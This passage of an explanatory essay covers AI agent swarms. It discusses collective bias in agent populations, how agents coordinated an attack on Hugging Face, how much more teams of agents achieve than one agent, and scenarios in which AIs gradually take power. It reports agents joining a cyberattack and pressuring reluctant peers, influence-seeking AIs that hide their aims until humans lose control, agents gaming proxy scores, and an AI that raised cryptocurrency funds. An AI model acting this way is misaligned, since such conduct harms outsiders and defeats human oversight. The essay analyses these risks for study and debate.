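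The researchers tested 11 pairs of words on four language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model). Every population consisted of copies of one model. Some populations exaggerated a preference their agents already had. Others reliably favoured one word although their agents started out neutral, and some settled on the word their agents had initially disfavoured. Given the choice between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and GPT and Llama populations on "his", although individual agents had started with nearly identical preferences in all four models.

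Group size affected both the strength and the direction of these effects. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in populations of six or more. Larger populations were also more predictable. Above a certain size, the same word won whenever the population agreed. That size was two agents for one combination of model and word pair and about 10,000 for another. A few large Llama populations never agreed.

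Running the largest populations directly would have been too expensive, so the researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible five-round memory, and used these probabilities in a simulation. According to Shamim Quadir, who described the study for City St George's, University of London, they simulated up to a million agents. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models where the researchers compared the two.

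Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", by which they mean a difference between what agents prefer alone and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values. By this measure, a population that overcame its members' prejudice would also count as misaligned. The game is very simple, and all four models are well behind those of late 2026. In a richer version, where the agents gave short reasons for their choices, neutral agents still produced biased groups and the bias still grew with group size, but reversals need further testing. Flint told Quadir that he saw no reason why group size wouldn't affect collusion or deception, though the study tested neither.

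A population can agree on a word without having a common goal, just as a country can have everyone drive on the right, so a convention like this doesn't make it a group agent. Even so, the results make it risky to predict what thousands of copies will do by testing one or even ten of them.

### One mind or many in the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face is a test case with much more capable agents. About 700 of the 1,200 communicating agents joined it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they organised themselves on a shared message board. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget, and the successor gave out roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed work on, specialised in parts of the attack, and used the words "HOLD" and "VETO"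 to avoid interfering with each other. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, but at least one declined because it judged the activity malicious.

Some of this evidence supports the comparison with a beehive. METR found that agents sometimes gave up their chance of completing their own task to gather information for the group. They also immediately understood very terse messages, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar problems.

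Other details look more like cooperation between separate agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a hierarchy with its own management rules. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains people in cybersecurity, told CBS News that a swarm divides up the work and leaves notes for the next agent, as a human team might. The agents also broke each other's holds and complained about it, and they sometimes had to press reluctant members to do what the group wanted, which a single mind wouldn't have to do with its own parts.

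On List's test, the second reading seems stronger. METR could explain most of what happened by what particular agents knew and wanted, although its report sometimes treats "the board" as if it were an agent. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks, so they shared a problem as well as having similar weights. More evidence could change this judgement, because METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records.

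### How many AIs are liable?

Courts may have to count AIs before philosophers agree on how to do it. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone in 2030 who asks a Claude agent to improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and works with several agents based on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI calls because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The 18 Claudes might be one agent or 18. The other companies' agents might even be part of the same agent as the Claudes, if they all worked together closely enough.

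Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need to establish. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a responsible person, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity identifies the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Some legal scholars think thin identity is enough. Jack Balkin, for example, argued in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among the people involved.

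Arbel and colleagues reply that owners can't fully control or monitor their agents, so punishing owners won't always prevent harm. They want the law to be able to penalise an AI directly, for instance by confiscating its funds. An AI that needed the money for its goals would then have a reason to obey the law, whether or not it was conscious. But the law would have to penalise the right AI. If one of the 18 copies broke the law and a court took money from another copy with different goals, the guilty copy would have no reason to change. If all 18 had the same goals and one budget, it wouldn't matter which copy had broken the law. Arbel and colleagues therefore want to group AIs by shared goals, and they propose a new type of company, owned by people but run by AIs, to make those groups visible.

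Even if we count the agents correctly, there may be some harm that nobody fully answers for. List calls this a "responsibility gap". His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the ferry company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. List thinks holding the company itself responsible might have closed the gap. A similar gap could open if an AI caused harm even though its developers, owners and operators had all been careful. With a swarm, it might also be impossible to find one AI whose actions explained the harm.

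List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it could reason morally or if someone had agreed in advance to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI's quality. It also argues that a liability agreement can fill a gap in responsibility only if there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. Such an agreement would still help in practice when a swarm causes harm, because injured people would know whom to sue and the court wouldn't first have to decide whether it was dealing with one AI or many.

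## How much more can many AIs do than one?

Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI copies would be a threat only if a large population of AIs could do far more than a single one. A group might do so because its members have different skills, or because many similar agents can divide the work and finish sooner. The idea of patchwork AGI depends mainly on differences in skill, but most of the recent evidence about swarms concerns dividing work.

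### General ability from specialised agents

Eric Drexler set out an early version of the idea in 2019 and called it Comprehensive AI Services. He pictured AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does one bounded task, such as translating a document, and then stops. The collection is "comprehensive" because one of its services is developing new ones for jobs that no existing service can do. AI could then become superhuman at every kind of task without any single system having goals beyond its current task.

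Tomašev and colleagues take up this idea in their account of patchwork AGI, but focus on agents that deal with each other directly. An agent would pass a task to whichever agent had the best skills or tools for it. If no single agent could do the task, several could break it into smaller parts or work on it together.

In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the request. It asks Agent B, which can search the web, to find market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse trends, using those figures and the market news. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. In the example, none of the four could have produced the report alone.

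Cost is one reason to expect such networks. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, which creates demand for specialists. Specialists also need a common way to communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents exchange messages and tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards could matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. If connecting agents remains difficult and costly, the network will stay sparse and general intelligence will take longer to emerge.

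Patchwork AGI might also be hard to notice. No company would have to build it deliberately, and it could appear suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator. The researchers suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their agents can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. Some members of the network might be people, hired for narrow jobs by agents that set the overall goals.

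### Could one general model do it all?

But one capable general model could probably write the whole report if it had a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code, because the specialists, agents B, C and D, differ mostly in their tools.

General models have also improved quickly since Tomašev and colleagues made their case. They pointed out that most models couldn't reliably finish software tasks that take people three hours or more. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours about half the time.

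Models may also be taking over the job of organising the team. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (March 2026) observed that researchers had spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy and roles affect human groups, but that hardly anyone had applied this work to AI reasoning. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to design teams of agents as carefully as they would build a company, but in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* he says he was wrong, because the models learned to organise themselves. Understanding AI describes the same change at OpenAI, which presented agent systems with a strict formal hierarchy in 2025 but now has agents that choose their own structure for each task.

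Cost and access weaken the objection. A company has no reason to pay for a highly capable model to sort its invoices if a cheap one does it well. And an agent with permission to use a bank's records can do things that a more capable agent without permission can't. Specialists could therefore remain useful even if one model had every skill. But a general model could also fill all four roles in the financial example with copies of itself, which would make the group a swarm of similar agents with temporary jobs. How much such a group can do depends largely on how well the copies divide their work.

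### Stepping on toes

Economists measure how well work divides among people with the "stepping on toes" parameter, λ (lambda). N workers together achieve as much as N^λ workers who never get in each other's way. If λ is 1, a thousand agents do a thousand times as much as one, and if λ is 0, they do no more than one.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimated λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Understanding AI. The table shows how many agents working without interference would achieve as much as a swarm.

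| Agents in the swarm | Equivalent if λ = 0.5 | Equivalent if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 |

The swarm finishes sooner than a single agent but uses more computing power. A job that takes one agent 1,000 hours would take 1,000 agents about 8 to 32 hours. Together they would work about 8,000 to 32,000 hours, so they would use 8 to 32 times as much computing power.

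Ord says his range is very close to economists' estimates for human teams. This is a little surprising, because AI agents should have advantages over people. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can exchange information very quickly, may be copies of one model, and can all deal directly with one coordinator instead of through layers of managers. If Ord is right, these advantages have not yet made swarms better than people at dividing work.

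λ could rise as companies get better at training agents to cooperate. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said in September 2026 that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit this picture fairly well. The model's system card compares one agent with groups of 10, 30 and 100. Understanding AI reports that going from one agent to 10 brought the largest improvement, and that gains beyond that were much smaller. In two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. Ord's range implies something similar. With λ between 0.5 and 0.7, 10 agents need about three to five times as long as 100 to do the same amount of work, or roughly six to ten hours instead of two.

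### Which tasks benefit

A single value of λ can't capture the large differences between tasks. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes a Google DeepMind study from late 2025, not yet peer-reviewed, which suggests that a team of agents often does worse than a single agent. Whether a task could be split into independent parts mattered more than how difficult it was. Financial analysis split well because several agents could read news reports, filings and business records at the same time. It is also the standard example of patchwork AGI, so that example is one of the more favourable cases for teams.

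Some tasks can keep very large teams busy. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built a "Virtual Biotech" in which a chief scientist agent directs 10 types of specialist. The system can copy the specialists to run thousands of agents in parallel. Zou's team used it to turn messy records of 55,984 clinical trials into an organised dataset, a job that agents can divide up by trial.

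Teams do much worse when agents have to decide things together. Zou found that even when every agent knew which one was the expert, the group tended to look for a compromise instead of deferring to it. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes an informal test in which fifty agents had three hours to build a civilisation in the video game. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

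### When more agents make the answer worse

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) studied joint decisions under much more controlled conditions. A group of agents tries to identify a national flag, but each agent sees only a randomly chosen piece of it. In the main version, the agents then talk in pairs. One agent tells the other which country it thinks the flag belongs to, sometimes with a reason, and the listener remembers up to eight messages. The group's score is the share of agents that end up with the right country, averaged over many games.

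Talking to each other helped the agents, but only up to a point. The researchers tested groups of 4 to 128 copies of GPT-4o, and groups of 16 were the most accurate. Shaw reports in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* that 128 agents did no better than far smaller groups, although each added agent required more computation.

When the large groups failed, it was mostly by splitting into camps. They agreed on the wrong country less often as they grew. In one game the flag was French, and four agents didn't have enough evidence to identify it. Sixteen agents correctly agreed on France, but 64 divided between France and Peru. Both flags have red and white vertical stripes, so a piece of the French flag without any blue fits Peru equally well. A larger group has more agents that have seen blue, but also more that can reinforce each other's belief in Peru.

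Accuracy also depended on how the agents communicated and which models they used. When every agent saw all the others' answers, changing the instructions for weighing those answers raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. In another version, a manager that saw none of the flag chose the answer after reading reports from eight agents. GPT-5.4 was right 57% of the time as manager, compared with about 48% for GPT-4o. Teams that mixed the two models also did better than teams of only one. The models were about equally accurate alone but made different mistakes, so they could correct each other in ways that identical copies could not.

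Sixteen is not a general limit on the size of a useful swarm. The researchers varied group size only with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and they warn against drawing conclusions about swarms in real use. The game would also have been much easier if the agents could have shown each other their pieces of the flag. The game does show that λ can't describe every task, because adding an agent sometimes made a group worse, which can't happen under the λ formula.

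### A team against one agent with the same resources

A team uses more computing power than a single agent, so it might do better only for that reason. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports on a test that gave both the same amount. Stanford researchers compared a single agent with five kinds of team, using four models and two tests of multi-step reasoning. The single agent almost always did as well or better. The researchers attribute this to teams losing information whenever one agent hands its results to another, while a single agent keeps everything in one line of reasoning.

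Teams did have an advantage when the researchers corrupted much of the input text, because dividing the work helped filter out the noise. Weaker models also gained more from working in teams.

Scientists at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, reached a different conclusion in a paper released on 17 September 2026. Understanding AI reports that their teams of AI agents scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. If that result holds more widely, teams can do things that a single agent can't, however fast it runs.

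The two findings may be compatible. The Stanford tests used older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, on text-based reasoning problems. In the Microsoft and Berkeley tests, teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. A single agent can lose track of a long task because it can attend to only so much text at once, and models often overlook information in the middle of a long document. Dividing the task gives each agent less to keep track of. This advantage may not last, because a future model with a better memory might not need the help.

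### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's best-known result with a swarm had no comparison group. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether smooth solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its swarm of about 10,000 agents had settled the question. According to Naam, the run lasted 88 hours.

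Naam treats the problem as solved, but OpenAI's proof can't qualify for the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize before late 2028. The institute pays only once a proof has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

Even if the proof is correct, the number of agents may have had little to do with it. Brown said he had no evidence that the problem required 10,000 agents. He thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tested this because such large runs are expensive. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, giving most of the credit to the underlying model. Brown has worked on cooperation between agents for years, so he had little personal reason to understate its value, though his answer also makes OpenAI's new model look good.

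Ord's range gives a rough estimate of how much time the extra agents saved. The swarm did 880,000 agent-hours of work, equal to one agent running for about a century. If λ stayed between 0.5 and 0.7 for mathematics and for groups this large, 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days instead of just under four. A single agent would have needed between one and six years, assuming it could stay on track for that long. On these figures, the swarm cut the time from years to days, but the model was already capable of finding the proof.

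### Speed and intelligence

Ramez Naam, a futurist and writer, made the general argument in October 2026 that adding agents increases speed rather than intelligence. He accepts that large groups solve many problems sooner, but argues that their intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems, levels off very quickly.

Naam's argument depends on how output grows as agents are added. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling it takes four times as many agents. If the power is 0.1, doubling it takes 1,024 times as many. On a logarithmic curve, returns eventually fall even faster. Going from 10 agents to 100 might add five points to a score, and the next five points would take 1,000 agents. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to a logarithmic curve or something worse, though he admits there is less data than he would like.

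Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often assume much more. Naam cites an illustrative model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so λ is 1. In a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, as if researchers helped each other more than they got in each other's way.

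Ord's estimate and Naam's argument can both be right, because they are about different things. λ measures how much work a group gets through. A swarm could do 126 times as much work as one agent and still fail at a problem that needed an idea none of its members could have.

How much extra agents help with a hard problem depends on each agent's chance of solving it. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of finding a proof, independently of the others. With 100 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. If each agent's chance is one in a million, even 10,000 agents have only a 1% chance between them. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, which makes extra copies less useful. The group also has to recognise the right answer when one of its members finds it, which is much easier with a computer program that either runs or crashes than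 with a business strategy.

Understanding AI replies to the general argument by saying that speed can be converted into capability. A swarm that runs many AI experiments at once doesn't make its members smarter, but it can help produce a smarter model sooner. Brown doubts that swarms will make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speed-up. Researchers can also often check their progress along the way, and being able to do so helped teams in the Microsoft and Berkeley tests.

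Naam has some evidence against a large effect. OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) per researcher, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. The gap is striking, even though tokens are not agents and better experiments could be worth more than additional ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the limit on how much research can happen at once as a constraint on self-improvement, separate from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

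Speed can also be a great advantage without greater intelligence. An attacker can find a software flaw before the defenders fix it, and a trader can act on news first, without being smarter than their rivals. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, a swarm needs about 130 to 900 agents to do a month of one agent's work in a day, provided the work can be divided.

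## Could AIs gain power without any of them planning it?

An owner gets the most from a swarm that does a month's work in a day by letting it run without waiting for people. A company whose managers approve every price change will lose orders to one that leaves pricing to AI, which puts pressure on those managers to delegate more. Governments face similar pressure if rival states automate their armies and ministries. If enough companies and governments respond by delegating, AIs could end up making most of the important decisions, even though no AI sought power and few people wanted to give it up.

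Delegation would also make people's consent matter less. Employers listen to workers partly because workers can strike, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxes, officials and soldiers. Once AI can do the work, bring in the revenue and guard the borders, employers and governments lose much less when people refuse to cooperate.

### Getting what is easy to measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins by arguing that trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning widens the gap between these two tasks because it can search through far more strategies for hitting a measurable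 target.

Christiano expects the targets to drift away from what people meant by them. A police force that has to reduce reported crime might discourage people from reporting it. Companies could raise their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, while advisers persuaded shareholders that their money was changing the world. People would correct the targets for a while, until the system became too complex for them to understand. They might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because for some time they really would be getting richer.

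None of this requires an AI to want power, but the scenario in the second half of Christiano's essay does. He argues that training could produce AIs that seek influence, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Such AIs would make themselves useful and look harmless until, for example, a war or cyberattack caused so many automated systems to fail that people couldn't recover control. They would each be planning, though not necessarily together.

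### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch directs attention away from individual AIs and towards processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

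In his main example, the "production web", technology companies start selling software that studies a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated firms in materials, construction and utilities negotiate so quickly that they increasingly trade with each other, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together, these firms can soon operate without outside suppliers. One of them then develops software that replaces engineers, including those who improve the management software. Within a few years, most human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

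The web's companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Prosecutors struggle to prove any harm, because the legal test is consumer welfare and goods are plentiful and cheap. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humanity dies.

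Critch then changes the details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. The ending is the same each time because competition works as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations. If one company slows down, a faster one takes its customers. Realigning or shutting down a single AI would therefore change little. Critch wants both to reduce the competitive pressure and to give each AI strong preferences against marginalising people.

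The three versions illustrate what a robust process would look like, but Critch chose their endings, so they can't show that this process is robust. The story also contains more misalignment than its moral suggests, because a company that faithfully served its shareholders would care whether they could breathe. The companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned for productive business practices in the early days of the software.

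### Selection among AIs

Competition also acts on the AIs themselves. Natural selection occurs whenever things vary, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer copies because of those traits. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that AIs meet these conditions and that selection often favours selfish traits. "Selfish" here describes effects, not motives. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs counts as selfish, because people lose some control over what happens inside those AIs.

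Even a small advantage adds up. Suppose one version of a model has 1% of all users and its user base grows by 10% each month, while the number using other versions stays the same. It will have half of all users after about four years, whether they prefer it for its better answers or have become dependent on it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a small case of an AI trait spreading by itself. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes turned into "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character who could be manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about them, and these texts became part of later models' training data. A few lines of prompting could then make Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, behave similarly. But AI companies now usually adjust their public models to keep Sydney from appearing, so people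 can also select against a trait.

For now, people do much of the selecting, and they can favour obedience, as breeders do with dogs. But this protects people only from traits that buyers can see and dislike. A company might knowingly choose an AI that served it well but harmed everyone else.

### Why the economy, culture and the state might fail together

Kulveit and colleagues explain why large institutions serve people at all. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting, but also without trying to, because institutions have always needed human work and cooperation. The researchers think the unintentional influence is probably larger, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

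| | Deliberate influence | Why it has needed people | What AI could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Strikes, boycotts, choice of employer | They produce the goods and buy them | Workers, and with them much consumer spending |
| Culture | Education, criticism, moderation | They create ideas and pass them on | Authors, audiences and companions |
| State | Votes, protests, public consultations | They pay taxes, run offices and serve as soldiers | The tax base, administration and security forces |

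In the United States, workers' pay has been about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies make coffee because people want it and have earned the money to buy it. If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers wanted.

An ideology that destroys its followers eventually has nobody left to spread it, which has limited the harm such ideologies can do. If AIs could spread one instead, it could do far more damage before dying out.

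Kulveit and colleagues compare AI's effect on the state to that of oil. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and they can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Profits from AI could have the same effect. Automated police and soldiers would remove another limit on rulers, since even dictators have needed people willing to carry out their orders. The comparison doesn't imply that this outcome is inevitable, since Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil.

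Using one of the three systems to correct another can create a new problem. If wages collapsed, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve the immediate problem but make citizens dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Influence between the systems can also work against people. Tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that profited from automation could do the same.

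The researchers distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people become richer but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while people's share of income falls from 100% to 10%. They would have twice as much income as before, but would direct only a small part of economic activity. They would become poorer in absolute terms if AIs outbid them for things that don't grow with the economy, such as land. Whether that happens depends on who owns the land and whether governments protect people's access to it, so the case for relative disempowerment is easier to defend.

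### Could people agree to stop?

Together, these writers' arguments come to six claims:

1. Companies and states that delegate more to AI do better than those that delegate less.
2. The rest copy them or lose influence.
3. People have influence largely because institutions need their work and cooperation.
4. People will not agree to stop while they still can.
5. AIs that serve their owners faithfully will not prevent the outcome.
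6. Ownership and votes will not protect people once nobody needs their work.

The claim about pressure to delegate is easy to accept if AI does the work better or more cheaply. The last three claims are much more doubtful.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes the assumption that people would let AIs gain power gradually. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, while in real societies a threat also produces opposition. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He also points out that expectations can themselves change events. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could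 set off strikes, new laws or violent conflict before any such AI existed. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

Some opposition is already visible, for example in local campaigns against American data centres. But Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes, protests and revolution. They think these would lose their force as AI replaced strikers and helped police predict unrest. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they would be poorly directed and that states that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

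People have the most power to stop the process while institutions still need them, but that is also when AI is making them richer and the danger is hardest to see. A law requiring human approval of major decisions would slow all companies in a country equally, so none would be at a disadvantage to domestic rivals for keeping humans involved. Foreign competitors could still move faster, so the hardest part would be getting governments to agree. Jedlička makes a good case that people would resist, but not that they would win or that the conflict would leave them safer.

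### Loyal AIs and failed bargains

Loyal AIs also seem to have little reason to stay silent. An automated chief executive that served its shareholders could tell the board where competition was leading and offer to negotiate with other companies. Boards would have AI advisers at least as capable as the AIs that ran their rivals.

A board might still choose to give up control. Suppose that two companies each earn $10 million if both make their AIs consult the board before important decisions. If only one does, it earns $6 million and its faster rival earns $12 million. If neither does, hasty decisions leave each with $8 million. Each company earns more by dropping the consultations, whatever the other does, so both drop them and earn $8 million instead of $10 million. This could happen even if their AIs were perfectly obedient and warned the boards. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally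 that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI followed its own instructions.

Capable AIs might solve this problem by arranging a deal in which each company consults its board as long as the other does. The companies would need a way to check on each other, and competition law might forbid rivals to agree to slow down. With thousands of companies, a law would probably work better than private deals.

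Failed bargains explain a loss of control better than they explain extinction. Competition may force companies to produce and invest as much as they can, but it doesn't determine how they ultimately use the proceeds. Keeping people alive would take a tiny share of the output of an economy vastly larger than today's, and loyal AIs would have good reason to set that share aside. For Critch's scenario to end in extinction, something else has to go wrong. The AIs might not be loyal, or a war might force every side to put its last resources into fighting. The cost of caring for people could also matter more early on, when a small disadvantage might decide which companies survived.

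### What shares and votes would still do

Pensioners keep their savings and their votes even though no employer needs their work. If courts and police continued to enforce the law, everyone else could be in the same position. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep benefiting from growth through shares, redistribution or a universal basic income. But they worry that people's rights would come to mean little in practice. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. Voters would still choose the government, but that government might no longer understand or control what the state did.

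Pensioners may not be a good guide, because they live among people whose work is still needed, and the officials and soldiers who protect their rights are humans who can refuse an unlawful order. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it. Delegation alone would not cause this, since forces loyal to lawful authority would obey. If the AIs that enforce the law are reliable, shares and votes could keep protecting people for a long time, but very unequally, because many people own no shares and would have only their votes.

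### Can market prices restrain AI agents?

Economists have begun to model part of this argument. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert some of their computing power to a task that their owners don't want. The agents don't conspire, and each acts as if it can't affect prices or risks. Gabor Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but he published the paper on 25 November as his own view.

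Each firm in the model has a fixed amount of computing power, and its agent diverts an amount b. The agent values the firm's profit, but also a "proxy score", such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. It maximises

m × profit + ψ log(1 + b/b₀),

where ψ (psi) is the weight on the proxy score, b₀ sets how quickly the extra reward from diversion declines, and m is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep after possible economy-wide losses. If the agent diverts anything, it continues until one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it added to the score:

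m × marginal profit = ψ/(b₀ + b).

Prices limit how much computing power the agents divert. If agents throughout the economy divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful computing power more profitable, so each agent has more to lose by diverting another unit.

A shared risk weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that as total diversion rises, so does the probability of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output, and cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of agents harming outsiders. The disaster reduces profits but not proxy scores, because an agent keeps its credit for passing a test even if the firm later loses its income. As the danger rises, m falls, useful work becomes less attractive and the agents divert even more.

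The economy can therefore settle in very different states. In one of Pinter's examples, a disaster would destroy 99% of output, and the agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of computing power, depending on what they expect the others to do. The probability of disaster is about 14% when they divert 3%, and almost 99% when they divert 87%. In the 87% state, hardly any profit is likely to survive, so the agents have little reason to do useful work. After small errors in expectations, the economy returns to the 3% or 87% state, but such errors push it away from the 35% state.

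To gauge realistic magnitudes, Pinter had four language models each make three assessments of 10,000 imaginary software firms over one year. Their central estimates imply that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of computing power, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss. The common risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion, and none of the 12 central assessments led to more than one possible state. But two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied had loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

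These figures are not measurements. The low level of diversion is mostly an input, because the models were asked how much agents would divert without a common risk. The calculation adds only that feedback between diversion and risk does little to raise either if both start low.

Putting many firms' agents under one controller could reduce or increase diversion. A large controller would have a reason to divert less, because it would take into account that diversion endangers all its clients. But it would also take into account that diversion lowers the wages its clients pay, which makes diversion cheaper. If the shared risk is negligible, only the wage effect matters, and a single controller diverts more than many independent agents would.

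Pinter's agents can waste their owners' computing power, but they can't own anything, lobby or change the law, and all wages and dividends go to people. The model therefore assumes that property rights hold. It also keeps the agents' objectives fixed, so selection can't make them more selfish. Automation can still shift income away from workers. In one example, the share of tasks that need human labour falls from 65% to 55%, with computing power unchanged. The agents then divert about 7% of computing power, down from about 11%, because useful work now rewards them more. Output rises by 5%, wages fall by 11%, and firm owners' income rises by about 35%.

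## How would one AI or many win money, office and influence?

An AI agent that only wastes its owner's computing resources, as in Pinter's model, has little power. It would gain power if it had money to spend as it chose, a say over laws and officials, or the ability to change what people believe. Each of these can help it get the others, since money pays for lobbying and a large following attracts money. But a unified AI and a swarm would pursue them differently and face different obstacles.

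### Money

An AI can earn money by trading or by doing work that people pay for, such as writing software. But the law doesn't generally let it own what it earns, so the money belongs to the person or company that runs it. An AI that wanted funds of its own would need an owner who gave up control, or people willing to open accounts and sign contracts for it. Cryptocurrency removes part of this obstacle, because whoever has the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it without a bank checking that the holder is human.

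Two well-known cases involve cryptocurrency. One is Truth Terminal, a chatbot created in 2024 by Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin that summer, after it told him on social media that it needed funding for hardware and technical support. In October an anonymous user launched a cryptocurrency based on an obscene joke that the bot kept posting about. The bot endorsed it, the price soared, and speculators sent the bot large amounts, hoping for more publicity. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, dates its first million to 20 October. Walker gives two figures for the peak value of its holdings in 2025, about $50 million and more than $66 million.

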